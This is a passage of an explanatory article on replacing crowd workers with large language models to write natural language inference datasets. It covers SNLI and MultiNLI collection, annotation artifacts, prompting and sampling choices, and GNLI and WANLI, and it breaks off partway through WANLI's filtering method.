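# Replacing crowd workers with large language models in writing natural language inference datasets: label validity, cost and the risks of synthetic benchmarks

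## Natural language inference data and how crowd workers wrote them

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one piece of text follows from another. Each example in an NLI dataset pairs a premise, which the reader takes as given, with a hypothesis, which the reader judges against it. The pair is labeled entailment if the hypothesis is true given the premise, contradiction if it is false, and neutral if the premise doesn't determine which. From 2015 onwards, crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through an online marketplace, wrote the hypotheses for the large English datasets. Since about 2022, researchers have increasingly used large language models instead. This is cheaper, but it raises the questions of whether the labels are still correct and whether a test set written by one model is a fair test of another.

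*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) uses the premise "Two women are hiking in the wilderness" to compare human and model writing. A crowd worker wrote "There are two women outdoors" as the entailment and "There are two women in the living room" as the contradiction. "The women are sisters" would be neutral, because it could be true or false given the premise.

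The labels depend more on ordinary understanding than on strict logic. A sentence about two women in a living room contradicts one about two women in the wilderness only if both describe the same women at the same moment. Many early problems with NLI data came from leaving this assumption unstated.

### The Stanford corpus and MultiNLI

Most later work copied the procedure used for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected on Amazon Mechanical Turk and described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Each worker saw a photo caption from an existing collection (the premise), but not the photo, and wrote three new captions (the hypotheses): one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. The instruction for each hypothesis therefore determined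 its label. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs, with premises averaging 14 words and hypotheses about 8.

Bowman and colleagues chose captions to address the problem of unstated assumptions about whether two sentences describe the same event. In their example, one sentence says a boat sank in the Pacific and the other says a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they report one event, but the pair is neutral if they report two. Tying both sentences to a single photo usually settles the question.

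For 56,951 pairs, about a tenth of the data, four other workers each chose a label. With the author's own label, each pair had five votes, and a label with at least three became the gold label, which the dataset treats as correct. For the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella", the votes were three neutral, one entailment and one contradiction, so the gold label is neutral. After an early batch contained random guessing, Bowman and colleagues restricted the relabelling to about 30 workers they trusted. All 20,000 development and test pairs were relabelled, but about 513,000 of the 550,152 training pairs have only the label their author was writing for.

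Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the procedure to build a second corpus, MultiNLI. It has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten kinds of written and spoken English, including fiction, government reports and telephone calls. Five of the ten appear only in the development and test sets, so models are also tested on kinds of text they were not trained on.

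| Result of relabelling | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All five labels the same | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| A single label matches the gold label | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| A single label matches the author's label | 85.8% | 85.2% |
| Gold label is the author's label | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| Gold label differs from the author's label | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| No label with three votes | 2.0% | 1.8% |

The 91.2% figure somewhat overstates how often checkers agreed with the writers, because the writer's own label is one of the five votes and needs only two of the four checkers to win. The 85.8% figure, which is how often an individual checker gave the label the writer intended, is a better comparison for a dataset where one person checks a model's labels. If the checkers are equally careful, a model-written dataset that scores 86% on such a check has done about as well as SNLI's crowd.

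Bowman and colleagues also report an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.70, which measures agreement among several labellers and corrects for chance. If the three labels are equally common, two labellers would agree a third of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.70 means they agree on roughly 80% of pairs. Kappa is 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. Labellers found it hardest to agree on what a caption leaves open, even with sentences written by people.

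### What the data are for

Large NLI datasets were originally built to train models, because the hand-labelled sets that came before SNLI mostly held fewer than a thousand examples each, too few for a neural network. They are also used to test models, and Williams and colleagues argue that NLI suits this because a system needs only a good grasp of what sentences mean, including tense, quantity, belief and ambiguity. Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, call NLI a standard tool for both evaluating and fine-tuning language models.

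The most important practical use of NLI today is checking whether a summary or answer is faithful to its source. Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method in *PrefixNLI*. An NLI classifier takes the source text as the premise and the model's output as the hypothesis, then estimates whether the source entails the output. Developers use this estimate to choose among candidate outputs or as a reward in training. Harary and colleagues also score each unfinished sentence as the model writes it, to steer the model away from words the source does not support. With their classifier, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model matched the faithfulness of the 8-billion-parameter version.

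*HalluScan* (2026) shows how a simple checker scores an answer for hallucination. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, and a classifier trained on MultiNLI estimates the probability that each claim follows from the most relevant passage of the source. The hallucination score is one minus the average probability. If an answer makes four claims with probabilities 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.05, the average is 0.72 and the score is 0.28, which is fairly low even though one of the claims is invented.

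Errors in the training data directly affect this use. If many pairs labelled entailment are actually neutral, the classifier learns to accept claims the source does not support. Captions and government reports also differ greatly from the summaries and chatbot answers that need checking. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) reports that the standard corpora transferred poorly in the first attempt to judge summaries with NLI, in 2019.

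### Annotation artifacts

In 2018 two groups found that the way crowd workers wrote the data had left patterns in it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. A label describes the relation between the premise and the hypothesis, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than always guessing the most common label, which scores 34.3% on SNLI. Theirs scored 67.0%. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on kinds of text seen in training and 52.3% on kinds not seen, against about 35% for guessing. They called these patterns annotation artifacts, meaning traces of how people wrote the data that give away the label without the reasoning the task should require.

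Most of the traces are word choices. In SNLI, generic words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" point to entailment, because the easy way to write something certainly true is to make the premise vaguer. Added detail, such as "tall", "sad" or a clause giving a purpose, points to neutral. "Nobody" and "never" point to contradiction, as does "sleeping", since a sleeping person is not doing what the caption describes. "Cat" also points to contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Length is another clue, since the median neutral hypothesis has 9 words, while 60% of entailments have 7 or fewer.

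Gururangan and colleagues think the 2,500 workers wrote so alike because they fell back on quick recipes, some of which the instructions suggested. SNLI's worked example gave the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the neutral sentence and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the contradiction. The entailment contains two of the words most typical of entailments in the dataset, and the neutral sentence has a purpose clause. The explanation fits well, but it is a conjecture from word counts. Gururangan and colleagues did not rerun the task with a different example to see whether the vocabulary changed.

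The number of pairs each worker wrote must have played a part as well. SNLI averages about 228 pairs per worker, and MultiNLI, which had 387 workers, about 1,100. Anyone who writes that many sentences to the same three instructions will settle into habits. In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) justify using the language model GPT-3 on these grounds, arguing that people reliably write correct examples but are much worse at writing varied ones by the thousand.

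*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tested how far the problem depends on how a dataset was built. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses beat guessing on six of ten NLI datasets and gained nothing on the other four. The largest gains were on the two datasets where people had written hypotheses to order, with 69.0% accuracy on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI. But the classifier also scored 86.6%, against 65.4% for guessing, on a dataset that researchers had converted automatically from another task's annotations, and Poliak and colleagues saw no clear rule linking the method of construction to the classifier's success. Writing hypotheses to order seems to produce artifacts reliably, though other methods can produce them too. A language model given SNLI's instructions would also be writing to order, so its hypotheses may have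 similar artifacts.

Poliak and colleagues also gave a simple way to find the guilty words. For a word *w* and a label *l*, divide the number of hypotheses that contain *w* and carry *l* by the number that contain *w* at all:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

A give-away word is one that appears with the same label in a very high share of its uses. In the part of SNLI that Proebsting and Poliak later examined, the share labelled contradiction is 0.93 for "Nobody" and 0.84 for "sleeping".

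Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into an easy part, which their classifier got right without seeing the premises, and a hard part, which it got wrong. The best of three leading NLI models of the time scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. Much of the models' apparent skill at inference could have come from recognizing vocabulary. These vocabulary patterns do not make any individual pair wrong. For example, "There are animals outdoors" does follow from two dogs running through a field. The problem is in the collection as a whole, so checking labels one pair at a time will not reveal it.

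### Why researchers turned to models

Price and speed are the obvious reasons to replace crowd workers with language models. Proebsting and Poliak describe the models as inexpensive, fast and always available compared with crowd workers, but add that their output needs checking.

Many languages have no human-written NLI dataset. Expert annotation is expensive, and the usual substitute is to translate an English set. Keinan and Tsarfaty studied the effect of this in Hebrew, where both existing NLI datasets were translations. They built a native set of 173,460 pairs from Hebrew data that people had already annotated for other purposes, such as question answering, using a language model to turn each question and its answer into a statement. Fine-tuning on translated data lowered the scores of their three strongest models on the native pairs by 0.26 to 0.29, on a scale from 0 to 1. *SEA-NLI*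 (2026), a dataset on Southeast Asian cultures, relies more on a language model. GPT-5.2 writes the premises in English and the local language, and then a hypothesis for each label.

Another reason is that crowd workers may be using language models themselves. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarize medical abstracts, then used a classifier they had trained to tell ChatGPT's summaries from older human ones. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model, depending on the classifier's threshold for counting a summary as machine-written. The sample was only 46 summaries by 44 people, and the confidence intervals for the two estimates together span 20% to 61%. Chatbots are also especially well suited to summarizing, so the rate may be lower for other tasks.

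Later estimates of model use vary widely. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, again put use at about a third for the same kind of task, this time with 161 workers on Prolific, which recruits research participants. In a second experiment, asking people not to use a model and showing them the text as an image cut the rate from 27.6% to 15.9%. The model-written summaries were more alike than the human ones, which matters for datasets whose examples are already too similar. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran one short opinion survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025 and flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk for suspected model use. They could not be certain who had used a model, but detection error seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

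The most direct and most reassuring evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users to their 712,930 Prolific submissions. Although 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, they used it on only 1% of submissions, with no rise over three years, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the cases. This is compatible with the high rates for summaries, since most Prolific work is not summarizing. The count covers only Prolific and leaves out other chatbots, which three quarters of the donors also used more than once a month.

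*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers said they had seen LLM use in their data. To identify it, they relied mostly on AI-like style and suspiciously fast completion, so they will have missed some cases and wrongly suspected some workers.

None of these studies measured hypothesis writing for NLI specifically. Workers have to produce text from instructions that fit in a single prompt, so the task is closer to summarizing than to answering multiple-choice questions, although an eight-word sentence gives them less reason to use a chatbot than a hundred-word summary does. SNLI and MultiNLI predate ChatGPT, so this problem does not affect them. Builders of new datasets, especially those collected on Mechanical Turk, now have to show that people wrote the hypotheses.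 If a worker pastes in a chatbot's sentence without disclosing it, the builder doesn't know which model wrote it or from what prompt, whereas a builder who runs the model directly can at least record both.

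## Asking a model to write a hypothesis for a given label

A builder who runs the model directly can give it the crowd workers' job. The builder gives the model a premise, asks for a sentence that must be true if the premise is, and labels the pair an entailment. Similar instructions produce the neutral hypothesis and the contradiction. The instruction sets the label, as it did for most of SNLI's training pairs, so nobody has to read a pair before it enters the dataset. This label, called the intended label until someone checks it, is correct only if the model followed the instruction.

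Generating a hypothesis for a given label predates large language models. Starc and Mladenić (2016), in *Constructing a Natural Language Inference Dataset using Generative Neural Networks*, trained a small network on SNLI to write a hypothesis from a premise and a label, then used it to replace every hypothesis in the dataset. A classifier trained on the rewritten data scored 78.5% on the original test set, 2.7 points below one trained on the human data. Training on both gave the best score. Starc and Mladenić also observed that a hypothesis can fit its label and still be too trivial to be useful for training. For the premise "A man drives a red car", the entailment "A man drives a car" is correct but trivial, while "A person is sitting in a red vehicle" gives a classifier something to learn from.

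### SNLI's instructions as a prompt

Proebsting and Poliak tried the most literal form of the replacement, opening their prompt with the exact text that SNLI's crowd workers read, including the examples about two dogs running through a field. They added an instruction to return the three captions in JSON and a sample answer that repeats the dog examples. The prompt ends with the new caption, and one call yields a full set of three pairs.

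They ran this prompt on GPT-4, Llama-2 70b for Chat, Mistral 7b Instruct and Google's PaLM 2 for Chat, all with a temperature of 0.75 and a top-p of 0.9. Their budget covered a third of SNLI's training premises, or 44,543 captions, which gave 133,629 training pairs per model, plus 6,525 pairs for evaluation. They later dropped PaLM 2's pairs because they disagreed with too many of its labels.

They had also hoped to use models with public training data, so that they could check whether the data included SNLI. They tried OLMo-7B-Instruct, Dolly v2 12b and GPT-J 6b, but none could write accurate entailments.

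This left only an indirect test for copying. For each premise and label, Proebsting and Poliak measured the Jaccard similarity between the model's hypothesis and SNLI's, which is the number of distinct words the two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words across both. SNLI's "There are two women outdoors" and Llama's "There are people outdoors" share three of six distinct words, a similarity of 0.5. The four models averaged between 0.19 and 0.25, so they were not copying SNLI word for word. As the paper's reviewers pointed out, a model could still have paraphrased hypotheses it remembered. Proebsting and Poliak read thousands of examples and judged that the content differed as well.

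The model's task is close to the crowd's but not identical. SNLI's crowd workers could ask questions and were told not to reuse the same sentence. A model given one premise per call has no record of what it wrote for the others, so it can't follow that advice. Proebsting and Poliak also used a single prompt, and small changes of wording can alter a model's output considerably. Their results show how these models respond to SNLI's instructions, and a better prompt might have worked better.

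### GNLI: inventing the premises too

SNLI's premises are all photo captions, and MultiNLI's training set covers five kinds of text. In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) wanted to train classifiers that would work on kinds of text not seen in training, such as reviews, forum posts and scientific writing. The premises and hypotheses in their dataset, GNLI ("general NLI"), are therefore both model-written.

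Hosseini and colleagues began by having a model invent the kinds of text, which they call domains. The prompt for Google's FLAN-PaLM 2 L held 18 sample texts from eight domains, including news headlines, shopping reviews and Reddit posts, each marked with its domain and length. The prompt ended where the next domain name should come, and the model filled in a domain, a length and a text. The model generated certain kinds of forum disproportionately often and produced near-duplicates such as "travel forums" and "US travel forums". The researchers therefore looked through the domains in about 1,000 samples and picked 38 by hand, among them recipes, legal documents, song lyrics and stories for children. They then supplied the domain and length and had the model write only the text. Short premises average 21 words and paragraph-length ones 60.

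A second model, FLAN-PaLM 540B, wrote the hypotheses after prompt-tuning. A language model first turns each piece of its input into a vector, a list of numbers. Prompt-tuning places extra vectors in front of the input and adjusts only those during training, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The extra vectors match no real words, but they act as an instruction learned in training instead of one written by a person. Hosseini and colleagues used 100 of them. They preferred this method to ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the weights, because training is more efficient with so few numbers to adjust and the model is less likely to memorize its training examples. They made one pass through MultiNLI's 392,702 training examples, which took about 110 hours on 256 of Google's TPU chips.

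The tuned generator reads a premise and definitions of the three labels, then writes a hypothesis followed by the label. Unlike in SNLI's procedure, it isn't told which label to aim for, so the label is its own description of what it has just written. The labels still came out nearly balanced, at 35.4% entailment, 33.5% neutral and 31.1% contradiction, because the generator was tuned on MultiNLI, which is balanced. Hosseini and colleagues contrast this with WANLI, where GPT-3 received equal numbers of examples for each label but only 15% of the resulting dataset was contradictions. After discarding less than 1% of the output as malformed, they had 684,929 examples.

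Hosseini and colleagues first tried two simpler methods. Prompting a model without any training did not give good examples, though they don't say what was wrong with the examples. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same task, wrote many entailments that were pieces of the premise and many contradictions that were the premise with a small change, such as an added "not". These hypotheses fit their labels, but a classifier learns little from them. Hosseini and colleagues credit the better hypotheses from their later method to its larger model and to the restraint that prompt-tuning imposes. Since they changed the model's size and the training method together, their comparison can't show how much each contributed.

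### What training on GNLI achieved

To test GNLI, Hosseini and colleagues trained T5 classifiers of three sizes on it and on older datasets, including ANLI, for which crowd workers wrote hypotheses meant to fool strong models. They then scored the classifiers on TRUE, a benchmark of 11 datasets in which people judged whether a summary, a dialogue reply, a claim or a paraphrase is consistent with a source text. None of the training data came from TRUE. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the percentage chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen consistent text above a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100.

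| Training data | T5 small (60 million parameters) | T5 large (770 million) | T5 XXL (11 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 63.48 | 77.84 | 82.79 |
| ANLI | 51.77 | 81.46 | 82.98 |
| WANLI | 65.21 | 79.72 | 83.72 |
| All three combined | 65.33 | 82.20 | 85.69 |
| GNLI | 72.06 | 84.72 | 85.75 |

GNLI beat the best single alternative by 6.85 points for the smallest classifier and 2.03 for the largest. Combining the three older sets works about as well for the largest classifier, where GNLI leads by only 0.06 points. The case for GNLI is strongest for small, fast classifiers, where it leads the combination by almost 7 points.

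When Hosseini and colleagues cut GNLI to 392,000 examples, the size of MultiNLI, the results barely changed, so the gain did not come from having more examples. It may have come from GNLI's wider range of domains, its longer premises or the hypotheses themselves, but the experiments don't separate these causes. The longer premises probably matter, because TRUE's source texts include news articles, while MultiNLI's premises are mostly single sentences.

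An earlier synthetic dataset, TrueTeacher, was better than GNLI for training a model to check consistency. Summarization models wrote its summaries of news articles, and a classifier based on FLAN-PaLM 540B labeled each one as consistent with its article or not. A T5 XXL trained on TrueTeacher scored 88.06 on TRUE, compared with 85.75 for one trained on GNLI. Hosseini and colleagues expected this because TrueTeacher was built for checking consistency and has only those two labels. Someone who only wants to check summaries should probably collect real model summaries and label them. GNLI's method suits classifiers that need all three labels or that will be used on text nobody can predict.

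The largest classifier scored 91.77% on MultiNLI after training on GNLI, which contains no MultiNLI pairs, and 92.11% after training on MultiNLI itself. On ANLI, the GNLI-trained classifier scored 57.87% and the ANLI-trained one 73.37%. These results show that GNLI kept the conventions of MultiNLI, which was used to tune its generator, despite covering new domains. If MultiNLI's annotation artifacts are among those conventions, GNLI very likely has them too.

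Hosseini and colleagues did not release the data, so outsiders can't check this. They say others can repeat the method with a comparable model. Repeating it exactly requires a model that lets the builder train input vectors, which isn't possible with only text-prompt access to a commercial model.

### Choosing the premises

When premises are human-written, at least one sentence in each pair is real text. In the Turkish dataset TrMNLI, described in *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025), the premises are sentences sampled from folk tales, product complaints, travel blogs and forums, and the model Snowflake Arctic wrote only the hypotheses. This method is the obvious choice if the classifier will later read product complaints. However, dataset builders can use only text that already exists and that licences allow, which is why the older English sets lack reviews and forum posts.

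A model can also expand a small set of human-written text. Muharram and Purwarianti (2024), in *Enhancing Natural Language Inference Performance with Knowledge Graph for COVID-19 Automated Fact-Checking*, collected factual Indonesian sentences about COVID-19 from journals, books and government sites. They had ChatGPT paraphrase each sentence several times, then generated hypotheses for every paraphrase, which produced 18,750 pairs. Paraphrases vary the wording but add no new facts. Datasets built this way should keep all paraphrases of a sentence together in either the training or the test data, because otherwise the test will partly measure memorization.

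Generated premises need no corpus and give the builder control over topic, length and balance, as in GNLI. They may state things that are false, but this doesn't make an NLI label wrong, because the label depends only on whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. Hosseini and colleagues do warn against using such text to train models that learn facts. The quality of the writing also depends on the language. In *SEA-NLI*, where GPT-5.2 wrote the premises, native speakers rated the clarity and naturalness of the final Filipino items at 4.98 out of 5 and the Khmer ones at 3.62. These figures are rough, since only one person rated the Filipino items and two rated the Khmer, but the gap is wide enough to concern anyone generating text in a language with little online material.

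*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reverses the task by having the model keep an existing hypothesis and write a new premise to fit a target label. For a contradiction, the new premise must describe a scene that makes the hypothesis physically impossible. For a neutral pair, it must describe a relevant scene but leave the hypothesis's details unknown. The same hypothesis can then appear under all three labels, and when it does, its wording alone does not reveal the label.

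Keinan and Tsarfaty relied even less on a generator. Most of the hypotheses in their Hebrew dataset come from existing human annotations, and rules edit a detail of an entailment to turn it into a contradiction. An LLM judge then keeps the edited sentence only if it is grammatical and contradicts the premise. Only 40% of the 75,344 entailments yielded a contradiction that passed, so contradictions make up 17.6% of the corpus. A builder who uses this method and wants equal shares of each label has to discard entailments or find another source of contradictions.

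### One label or three per call, and how to word the request

Asking for all three hypotheses in one call is cheaper. Proebsting and Poliak needed 44,543 successful calls per model for their training pairs, and one call per label would have taken 133,629. A single call also lets the builder set rules that compare the hypotheses with each other. *SEA-NLI* prompts GPT-5.2 for three hypotheses whose lengths differ by at most four words, and a model that writes them in separate calls doesn't have the other hypotheses to match.

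Requesting one label per call lets the dataset builder control how many pairs each label has. If contradictions run short, the builder can ask for more. Muharram and Purwarianti used a separate prompt for each label and asked for several hypotheses each time, which made it easy to end with exactly 6,250 pairs per label.

With separate prompts, each label also needs its own wording, and small mistakes in it matter. Muharram and Purwarianti's entailment prompt asks for sentences "related to" the statement, which is a much weaker condition than following from it, and their neutral prompt asks for unrelated sentences. One resulting premise says that COVID-19 can cause inflammation that makes blood clots more likely, and its neutral hypothesis is about washing hands, wearing masks and keeping a distance. The label is correct, but a classifier can get it right by detecting the change of topic.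 A more useful neutral hypothesis stays on the topic and adds something the premise neither states nor rules out, like "The women are sisters" for the two hikers. Keinan and Tsarfaty's neutral pairs carry the same risk, because they match each premise with a hypothesis written for a different document.

Another mistake is to reverse the direction of inference. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) uses a template that gives the premise and the desired label, then asks for a short hypothesis that "entails", "is neutral with" or "contradicts" the premise. "Entails" is backwards here, because in NLI the premise should entail the hypothesis. For example, "Two brown dogs are running through a field" entails "Two dogs are running through a field", but if the second sentence is the premise, the first is neutral. A strong model will probably infer the intended meaning from the rest of the prompt, but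 a weaker one may take the wording literally and write a hypothesis that adds a detail to the premise.

Leaving the labels undefined is even riskier. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) gave GPT-4 a one-line request for "Entailment", "Contradiction" and "Neutral" hypotheses of a mathematical sentence, without defining the labels. GPT-4 later labelled 41.4% of its own neutral pairs as entailments. SNLI avoided the technical terms by using the phrases "definitely true", "might be true" and "definitely false", which helped crowd workers and probably helps models too.

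The wording of the instruction seems to matter less after tuning. Hosseini and colleagues tried a second version of their instruction and saw no meaningful difference, most likely because the generator had already learned the task from the 392,702 training examples.

### Examples and sampling settings

Examples show the model what the builder wants, and the model tends to copy them. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), an earlier version of their study, marks the give-away words that also appear in the prompt. "Outdoors", from the dog example's "There are animals outdoors", is a give-away word for entailment in the output of all three models. The capitalized "There" occurs in 16,707 of Mistral's hypotheses. Of these, 99% are entailments, and they make up more than a third of all the entailments Mistral wrote.

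The model most likely copied these words from the examples in the prompt, but the experiment can't prove it because nobody ran the same prompt with other examples. Some of the words would appear anyway in descriptions of outdoor photos, and "couch", which is in the contradiction example, also helps predict the label in SNLI's human-written data. Copying is a greater risk with the model than with crowd workers, because a worker reads the examples once or twice and then writes from habit, while the model processes them again in each of the 44,543 calls.

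The obvious remedy for this copying is to change the examples from call to call, drawing on many premises and many ways of writing each label. Muharram and Purwarianti dropped the examples altogether, which removes the source of copying but leaves only the definitions to guide the model. TrMNLI varied the instructions, using three prompting styles: one stressed factual content, one stressed varied language, and one left the model free.

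Temperature and top-p control how adventurous each choice of word is. At every step the model gives each possible next word a probability. With temperature *T*, a word with probability *p* receives a new probability proportional to

p^(1/T)

so a temperature below 1 makes likely words likelier. Top-p then keeps only the most probable words, stopping once their total reaches the chosen share. Suppose three words have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. At Proebsting and Poliak's temperature of 0.75, these become about 0.67, 0.27 and 0.06. The first two already total more than 0.9, so top-p removes the third, and a word that would have appeared one time in ten never appears.

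Proebsting and Poliak chose these values to balance varied wording against reproducibility. A low temperature makes a rerun more likely to give the same text, which helps others rebuild the dataset. A high temperature gives more variety but a greater risk of odd or wrong sentences. Temperature does little to prevent repetition across the dataset, because the model makes each choice without access to what it wrote for other premises. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions at a temperature of 0.75, and FLAN-PaLM 2 kept choosing forums as the domain even at 1. Hosseini and colleagues solved the forum problem by fixing the domain and length of every text in advance. The same approach would work for hypotheses if the prompt specified the kind of contradiction to write, such as a different place, number or time.

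### Commercial or open models

In 2023 and 2024, the argument for commercial models was quality. In Proebsting and Poliak's own check, GPT-4 wrote the requested hypothesis more often than Llama-2 or Mistral did, and the three models with public training data failed at the first step. But builders who use a commercial model depend on its provider, which can change or withdraw a model version, so they should record the exact version and date and keep all the raw output.

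Ownership of the output also needs checking. *SEA-NLI* released its data under the permissive MIT licence, on the grounds that OpenAI's terms assign ownership of GPT-5.2's output to the user. It also noted that its source material from Wikipedia has a separate licence. Before generating half a million pairs, it is worth checking whether the provider's terms also allow others to train models on the output.

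Open-weight models stay available and allow the kind of tuning GNLI needed. Models whose training data are also public can help check whether test items are new, even when another model generates them. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) wanted test items that no model could have seen. They took premises from Wikipedia articles and news pages written after 1 September 2026 and removed any that shared a run of 13 words with the pre-training data of the open OLMo models. The check doesn't cover closed models, because outsiders can't search their training data, but together with the recent date it makes earlier exposure very unlikely.

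### Generation with models of 2025 and 2026

Prompting alone now gives usable pairs, which it did not for Hosseini and colleagues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick each write hypotheses for half of their premises, without tuning either model. They used two prompt styles, one of which followed MultiNLI's instructions to crowd workers and included MultiNLI pairs as examples. Across both styles, volunteers who did not see the intended labels agreed with 85.6% of them, almost the same as the 85.8% for individual checkers in SNLI. Using two models takes little extra effort and keeps patterns in one model's writing from affecting the whole dataset, but earlier builders mostly did not do it.

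Newer models also follow much longer lists of instructions. *SEA-NLI*'s prompt for premises gives GPT-5.2 a profession and a cultural background, limits sentence length and requires local keywords. It also tells the model to adapt general topics to the country, so "shrimp curry" becomes "Phuket shrimp curry" for Thailand. The prompt for hypotheses adds rules against known artifacts. Revising the prompts while keeping the same model reduced the share of pairs that native speakers flagged for problems such as language errors or ambiguity from 8.75% to 4.12%, before any filtering. The size of the drop is approximate because the two samples differed in size and partly in who judged them.

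Because the newer models follow instructions well, they also reproduce the crowd's habits when a prompt asks for the crowd's style. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took a hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI and ran it on their new MultiNLI-style items. It scored 65.5%, compared with 54.3% on MultiNLI itself. Part of the difference may come from selection, since they kept only items on which every checker agreed with the intended label, and clear-cut items may be easier to guess. Still, there is no sign that a better model, given the old instructions and examples, writes less predictable hypotheses.

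Models also still write trivial hypotheses. A manual check of 100 synthetic items for *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (2025), which tests how models handle particular grammatical constructions, confirmed the overall quality of the data but found entailments that nearly repeated the premise and contradictions that swapped a single word for its opposite. Hosseini and colleagues saw much the same in the output of their 3-billion-parameter model, and Starc and Mladenić warned of the problem in 2016.

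It is harder to say how much better the newer models are at writing hypotheses that fit the intended label. Proebsting and Poliak themselves checked the pairs GPT-4 wrote from captions and agreed with 94.3% of the labels, compared with 85.6% agreement for GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. But the newer models worked from Wikipedia and news sentences, which are harder than captions, and the volunteers who checked their output were not native English speakers and spent a median of 21 seconds on each item. Neither study ran an old and a new generator on the same premises with the same checkers. A dataset builder could run such a test with only a few hundred pairs before choosing a model.

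## Generating sentence pairs first and labelling them afterwards

When a model is given a label and writes a sentence that doesn't fit it, the dataset records the wrong label unless somebody checks. The alternative is to get the text first and label it afterwards. A person or a second model can assign the label, or the builder can reuse an annotation made earlier for another purpose. If the generator produces a neutral sentence where the builder wanted a contradiction, the pair is still usable, because the labeller will call it neutral. But every pair needs an extra step, and the builder loses direct control over how many pairs each label gets. GNLI falls between the two designs, because its generator writes a hypothesis and then names its label.

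### WANLI: GPT-3 writes and people label

Liu and colleagues wanted examples that were harder and more varied than MultiNLI's. When they ran GPT-3 in 2021, language models were unreliable at following a description of a task but good at continuing a pattern. The WANLI method relies on pattern continuation. It needs an existing dataset and a classifier trained on that dataset. Liu and colleagues used MultiNLI and RoBERTa-large, which has 345 million parameters.

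The first stage finds patterns worth copying. The classifier goes through the training data five times. On most MultiNLI pairs it is right early and stays right, but on some its confidence in the correct label swings from one pass to the next. Earlier research had found that training on these ambiguous pairs makes classifiers more robust. Liu and colleagues left out telephone conversations and took the most ambiguous quarter of the pairs under each label, 98,176 in total, as seeds. For each seed they then found the four pairs with the same label that the classifier represented most similarly.

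These neighbours tend to share a kind of reasoning rather than a topic. In one group of five entailments, each hypothesis describes the part of a whole that the premise leaves out. For example, if 5 percent of routes lose money, then 95 percent make a profit or break even, and a statement about six states implies one about the other 44.

In the second stage, Liu and colleagues put the five pairs into a prompt with an instruction to write another pair with the same relationship. They used GPT-3 Curie, the second-largest version, and requested five new pairs per seed. From the group about remainders, GPT-3 produced the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied". After skipping badly formatted output, they had 372,404 pairs.

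The third stage discards most of these. In 79,278 pairs, more than a fifth, GPT-3 had simply repeated the premise as the hypothesis, and in 4,732 it had copied an example from the prompt. Removing these and a few other obvious failures left 287,241 pairs. Liu and colleagues ranked them by a measure they call estimated max variability. For a pair *x*, it is

σ(x) = max over labels y of SD( p₁(y | x), p₂(y | x), …, p_E(y | x) )

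where p_e(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives label *y* after epoch *e*, *E* is the number of epochs, and SD is the standard deviation. In words, the builder runs the new pair through the saved copy of the classifier from each epoch, measures how much the probability of each label varies across the copies, and keeps the largest of the three figures.

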